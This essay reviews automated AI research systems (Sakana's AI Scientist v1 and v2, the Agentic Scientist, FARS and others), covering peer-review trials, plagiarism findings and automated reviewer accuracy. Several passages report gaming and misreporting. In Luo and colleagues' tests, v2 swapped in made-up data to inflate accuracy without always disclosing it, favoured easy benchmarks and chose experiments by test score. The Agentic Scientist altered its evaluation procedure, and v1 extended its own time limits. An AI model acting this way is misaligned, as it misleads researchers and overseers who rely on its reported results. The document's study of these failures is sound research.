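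The test was small, with one topic, one dataset and one template. It also used GPT-4o, whereas Lu and colleagues got their best papers from Claude. Papoyan's *AI Scientist in Practice* describes an even smaller repeat by a student at Siegen, with the same dataset and model, at about €9 a paper. Three of eight experiments failed, and v1 marked four of its five ideas as novel although all five were already known. The papers had no citations newer than 2019, and several had empty frames where the plots should have been. This was coursework at Beel's own university, so it confirms that the problems recur in this setting but doesn't show how v1 performs elsewhere.

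For *CycleResearcher*, three experienced human reviewers scored ten papers from v1 without knowing who had written them. The average was 3.6 out of 10, compared with 5.5 for submissions to ICLR in 2024 and 6.4 for accepted papers. Papers from CycleResearcher, a competing system, averaged 4.8, but its developers had picked each one as the best of 100 attempts. The 3.6 is close to what the automated reviewer gave Claude's papers, so although that reviewer is unreliable on any single paper, its scores for v1's papers were about right overall.

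A later comparison is harsher but less informative. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) ran v1 with GPT-4o on 15 research proposals and had three newer language models grade the results. Two of the three gave every v1 paper 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score. But the researchers had used a language model to merge three v1 papers to make each one that was graded, which could spoil even decent work. Most of the other systems they tested also scored at or near the minimum, so the scores hardly distinguish the systems.

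### Were the ideas original?

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had experts look for earlier work behind 50 AI-generated research documents, including the ten v1 papers that Lu and colleagues had showcased. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers point by point). Two of the ten papers got a 5 and one got a 4, meaning that much of its method combined two or three earlier ones. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed all three scores.

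One of the two was "DualDiff", another two-branch diffusion paper. It had particularly impressed Lu and colleagues, who called it a "radically different take" on the idea behind "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising". According to Gupta and Pruthi, it corresponds closely to the Switch Diffusion Transformer, which other researchers had published earlier in 2024. Both use the same mechanism to divide the work between parts of the network and add a similar penalty to make those parts behave differently. "DualDiff" doesn't cite the earlier paper. The automated reviewer gave "DualDiff" a 5.

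Gupta and Pruthi call this plagiarism. Even with the study's limitations, three uncredited borrowings among ten papers that the developers had picked themselves is a poor result for a system whose ideas had all passed a novelty check. Gupta and Pruthi had told their experts to presume plagiarism and search for it, which could inflate the scores, and in four cases across the whole study the original authors lowered a score by two points or more. The study also included no human papers for comparison, so we don't know how many would fail the same search, and students sometimes reinvent existing ideas too.

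Gupta and Pruthi also tested that kind of check directly. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether language models could detect the copies. When given the original, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 each recognised about 89%. When they had to find it first through Semantic Scholar, as version 1 does, detection fell to 69% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude. Version 1 might do better because it gets ten rounds of searching, where Gupta and Pruthi allowed five. But the test cases were also easy, because each was deliberately copied from a single paper.

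## Did the later versions come closer to automated research?

The AI Scientist-v2 removed the template, the most obvious piece of human work in v1. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), most of them from the original team, described a system that starts from a broad topic and writes its own experiment code.

### What v2 changed

Version 2 begins with something like a grant proposal abstract instead of a change to existing code. It searches the literature while forming the idea, whereas version 1 searched only afterwards. An "experiment manager" then takes the idea through four stages: getting a simple prototype working, tuning settings such as the learning rate, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method one at a time to see which matter (an ablation study).

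Each stage is a tree search. A node in the tree is one complete attempt, with a plan, a script, results and plots. v2 runs several attempts in parallel, marks any that crash as "buggy", and then picks some nodes to extend. If a node is buggy, v2 tries to fix the error. Otherwise, a language model picks the most promising node by its results, training curves and plots, and v2 writes an improved version. The best node of one stage becomes the starting point of the next. The first stage allows 21 nodes and the others allow 12 each, and each node can run for up to an hour. In v1, every edit built on the one before, so a poor early choice was hard to undo.

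In v2, a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, checks the figures. If it finds a missing legend or a misleading plot, the node counts as buggy, as if the code had crashed. The model also compares figures with their captions while v2 writes the paper. Producing a whole paper takes several hours to about 15 hours.

### The workshop trial

The team then submitted three papers generated by v2 to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative and unexpected results and received 43 submissions in total. The ICLR leadership and the workshop's organisers had given permission. The human reviewers knew that some papers might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing them.

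One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45%. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the first paper, but the team withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

The successful paper proposes a training penalty that discourages a network's internal representation from changing much between one symbol and the next. The penalty was meant to help the network combine familiar parts in new ways. On made-up arithmetic expressions, it brought no significant benefit and sometimes interfered with training. The workshop invited negative results, so v2 needed only a clear account of a method that didn't work.

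The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At that 70% rate, three submissions picked at random would include at most one accepted paper about a fifth of the time. One acceptance out of three is therefore very weak evidence of how v2's papers compare with the human ones.

The two published reviews are also less reassuring than the scores. The team had found that the penalty applied to the network's inputs, and warned that readers might think the penalty applied to the "hidden state", the network's running memory. The reviewer who gave the 7 made this mistake. The reviewer who gave the 6 chose a confidence rating that means they quite likely didn't understand central parts of the paper.

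When the team read the code, it found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. That is a serious flaw in a paper about generalising to new expressions. A network can get a repeated expression right from memory, which could hide any advantage the penalty gave on new ones. The negative result may still be correct, but the experiment is a poor test of it. Neither published review mentions the overlap, which would be very hard to spot without the code.

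Yamada and colleagues judged this paper good enough for a workshop and none of the three good enough for the main conference.

### What people chose

Version 2 first generated about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme. The researchers then changed the prompt to ask for real-world applications, such as agriculture and public health, and got about twenty more. They picked three of the roughly forty ideas, ran the system several times on each, and read the finished papers to choose the best one for each idea. They did not edit the ideas, code, results or text.

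They defended calling this autonomous by arguing that choosing ideas is like deciding which experiments to fund, and that choosing papers is like a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues added that without any filtering, the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost.

This is a fair defence of the claim that v2 wrote the papers, but a weaker one of the claim that it did the research. One of the selection criteria was whether the code correctly implemented the idea, so people were doing the check that the 2024 paper had told users to do. Yamada and colleagues say they could have avoided the final selection by sending every paper to peer review, but then the reviewers would have had to do the sorting. The trial was also designed to test only whether v2 could succeed once, not how often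 it succeeds.

Publicity for the *Nature* paper left most of this out. UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) described the process as running "all without the assistance of humans", but the researchers wrote in the paper that they "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage".

### Do rising scores show progress?

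The *Nature* paper of March 2026 combined v1 and v2 and added a newer automated reviewer based on OpenAI's o4-mini. The reviewer's balanced accuracy was 69% on ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, after the model's training cutoff. Human reviewers' balanced accuracy was also 66%.

The errors behind these similar numbers are different. On the 2025 papers, the reviewer had a false positive rate of 52%, compared with 17% for the human committees. It offset this by rejecting only 17% of the good papers, while the committees rejected about half. If 5 papers in 100 deserved acceptance, it would accept about 54, of which 4 would be good. That is a slightly smaller share of good papers than the 2024 reviewer would accept in the same example.

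Lu and colleagues used this reviewer to compare papers that The AI Scientist had written with different language models. Scores rose with the models' release dates, which accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). They also rose as v2 got more nodes to search, but the averages stayed between about 3 and 4 on the ten-point scale. With the newest models, the papers' scores approached the reviewer's borderline for a workshop. Sakana AI called the trend with release date "a clear scaling law" of science, but that overstates the evidence, which is a straight line fitted to fairly scattered points. The line also covers papers from both versions, so some of the rise may come from the change of system.

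A lenient reviewer can still detect a trend if it is equally lenient to every model, but its bias might favour newer ones. Newer models write more fluently and leave out fewer sections. In human papers these traits tend to accompany good research, so a reviewer tested on human papers could rely on them as signs of quality. *The Little Scientist* (2026) raises a related problem, that a language-model reviewer shares the biases of the language model that wrote the paper. A reviewer that reads only the paper also can't find a fault like the 57% overlap, however good its judgement.

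Human reviewers missed that fault too, but they don't share a model's training, and the developers can't consult them thousands of times while tuning the system. The human reviews of v2 cover three papers from one workshop. They are better evidence per paper but can't show a trend.

### An independent test of v2

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, four tests designed to catch bad research habits. They invented a puzzle for this purpose, so that no language model could have seen it in training. A program must learn a hidden rule for sorting strings of coloured shapes.

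In the first, v2 had to choose test datasets from a list of twenty. Without any other information, it chose evenly across five levels of difficulty. When the list included the best known score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, up from 18%.

For the second, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers, so no legitimate method should score much above 80% or 70%. Version 2 reported accuracies of 97% or more in four of its twenty runs. It got these scores by replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or made-up data, not by looking at the test answers, and it sometimes didn't mention the replacement in the paper.

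The third trap gave v2 two equally valid measures of success, to test whether it would report only the more flattering one. It showed no sign of doing so, but in 16 of 40 runs it used something else instead of either measure.

The fourth result is the most worrying. Luo and colleagues gave v2's selection step five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst, and it picked the best one 82% of the time. When they reversed only the test scores, it picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, because that one now had the best test score. Researchers are supposed to set test data aside until the end, since choosing among many attempts by their test scores rewards luck. Tree search makes this worse because it produces many more attempts to choose from.

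The test used only one artificial task, and the researchers had to replace v2's usual coding model, which Anthropic had retired, with OpenAI's o3-mini. There was also no human comparison, and people can also pick easy benchmarks. But the study shows why reviewers would miss such faults. A language model checking for these four problems was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and logs. The researchers want journals and conferences to require both.

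*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote papers and reviewed one another's work. The agents checked papers reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas.

### Who reviews all these papers?

By 2026, it was technically easy to produce the flood of papers that the makers had warned about. Huxiu's *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026) reports that FARS, a system from the Shanghai company Analemma, wrote 100 short AI papers in 228 hours. At that rate, it could write 43 papers, as many as the ICLR workshop received, in about four days. A later run produced 166 papers at over $1,000 each, more than sixty times the price advertised for v1, so cost may limit the number of papers a little. An automated reviewer gave the first hundred an average of 5.05, compared with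 4.21 for human submissions to ICLR 2026. It seems more likely that automated reviewers overrate this sort of paper than that FARS writes better papers than the average ICLR author.

Ananya (2026) writes in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that peer review is already in crisis and that the AI tools that might relieve it have their own problems. Luo and colleagues also worry that the workshop success gives unscrupulous researchers a reason to submit generated papers under their own names.

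Sakana AI has responded with disclosure, watermarking its generated papers and recommending that others do the same. It withdrew the workshop paper to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules. Yamada and colleagues favour transparency about AI-generated work, but they left open whether reviewers should judge a paper on its merits before learning how it was written. Watermarking does not address the more worrying case of people who are unwilling to use it.

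Conferences have since taken different approaches to AI authorship. Agents4Science 2025 was the first to require an AI system as the primary author. It accepted a paper from the project described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, whose agents had failed with three of the four research ideas they tried. ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted a paper that people had produced with Sakana AI's next system and submitted under their own names.

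### The Agentic Scientist

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), again with Ha as an author, presented that system in October 2026. The system coordinates coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, which can work through a long programming project by themselves.

Each project starts with a working program, a second program that scores changes to it, and rules about what may change. Several agents then explore ideas in parallel and share their conclusions. For each idea, one agent writes a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a checklist, and another runs the experiments and must satisfy the checklist. The system then runs comparisons and ablations on the winning program. Finally, it writes a paper in which every claim links to a result, and a separate agent audits the numbers.

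In principle, this fixes several of v1's faults, but it also brings back starting materials very like v1's template. The system can draft these materials from a short description, though Lange and colleagues say this works for simple tasks and may fail for larger ones. They prepared the five tasks in their main evaluation by hand.

That evaluation covered 70 projects, using 14 combinations of language model and coding agent on each task. The automated reviewer generally gave newer models higher scores. Its scores also tended to rise with the measured results of the research (r = 0.44), which is some evidence that it responds to more than style.

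The individual projects are more impressive than anything from v1. One began with Doc-to-LoRA, an earlier Sakana AI method that turns a document into small adjustments to a language model, so the model can answer questions about the document without rereading it. With long documents, the adjustments for different passages interfere with each other. The system tried redesigning the network and changing the training, but neither raised accuracy above 51.7%. It then used the question to choose which passage's adjustments to apply, which raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two more changes raised it to 98.0%. The test was synthetic, with the model looking up four-digit numbers hidden in long texts, so the method may not work on real documents.

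In another project, the system designed an optimisation algorithm that matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard method, on five of seven simulated robot tasks that weren't used during the search. A third project raised a small language model's score on mathematics problems from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%, mostly by combining techniques that other researchers had published.

In two of the third project's three runs with one coding agent, the system changed how the model was tested, for example by letting it answer several times and take a majority vote. This raised the score without improving the training. The system had been told to improve the training, but not that the test had to stay the same, and none of the automatic checks caught the change. People found it when they reviewed the programs by hand. Lange and colleagues compare the change to v1 extending its own time limits.

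### What "(Co-)Discovery" means

The "(Co-)" in the full title, "Automated Scientific (Co-)Discovery", matters because the system's one externally reviewed paper was a joint effort between people and the system. The paper is about Error Diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method of working out how much each connection contributed to an error. People chose the topic, starting method, benchmarks and first checklists. A development version of the system worked out how to extend the method from two categories to many and got 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits. People then moved the best version of the method to simulated control tasks, where the system adapted it further.

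Before submission, the researchers checked the code, results and references. They added text equal to 17.5% of the draft and deleted 10.7%. They changed a claim that the method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to a claim that the two perform on par. They also removed citations that didn't support the text and added a missing citation to the original work on Error Diffusion. The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and ALIFE accepted the paper as a talk. The researchers then revised it more heavily, adding another 32.8%.

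The paper went further than v2's because it was accepted at a main conference, though ALIFE isn't one of the big machine-learning conferences that Lu and colleagues had used as their standard. People chose the question and corrected the conclusions, as Lange and colleagues openly acknowledge. They write that fully autonomous agents suffer from a limited "ideation radius", and they suggest using autonomous runs to screen many ideas cheaply and human guidance to turn the best ones into verified results. This is close to the most modest goal of 2024, which was to take a first look at more ideas than people have time for.

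Other developers have reached a similar view. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) has a scientist choose the hypothesis in each round and uses agents to help the scientist question what the system has done.

### AI-led research elsewhere in late 2026

Stronger models haven't settled whether AI can automate open-ended research. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a repost of a Nature Portfolio article, describes a test by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and his colleagues. They gave a system running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught its own fabrications, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, judged its own work too leniently and left much of its time unused. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who knew the problems better than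 an ordinary reviewer would, gave the system's papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Some other researchers thought a system with tighter controls would have avoided some of these problems.

Results are much better where a computer can check the answer. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten mathematical problems, each with a proof that software can verify, according to Huxiu.

Writing a whole paper that scientists can trust is still harder. In December, EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reported on a test of nine agents that had produced 135 papers. The researchers found integrity defects in 114 of the papers, and none of the 135 met all the criteria scientists had set.

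AI companies nevertheless present their systems as discoverers rather than just tools like a microscope, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first "discovery" in molecular biology. Some people think this framing doesn't fit how science works, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools.
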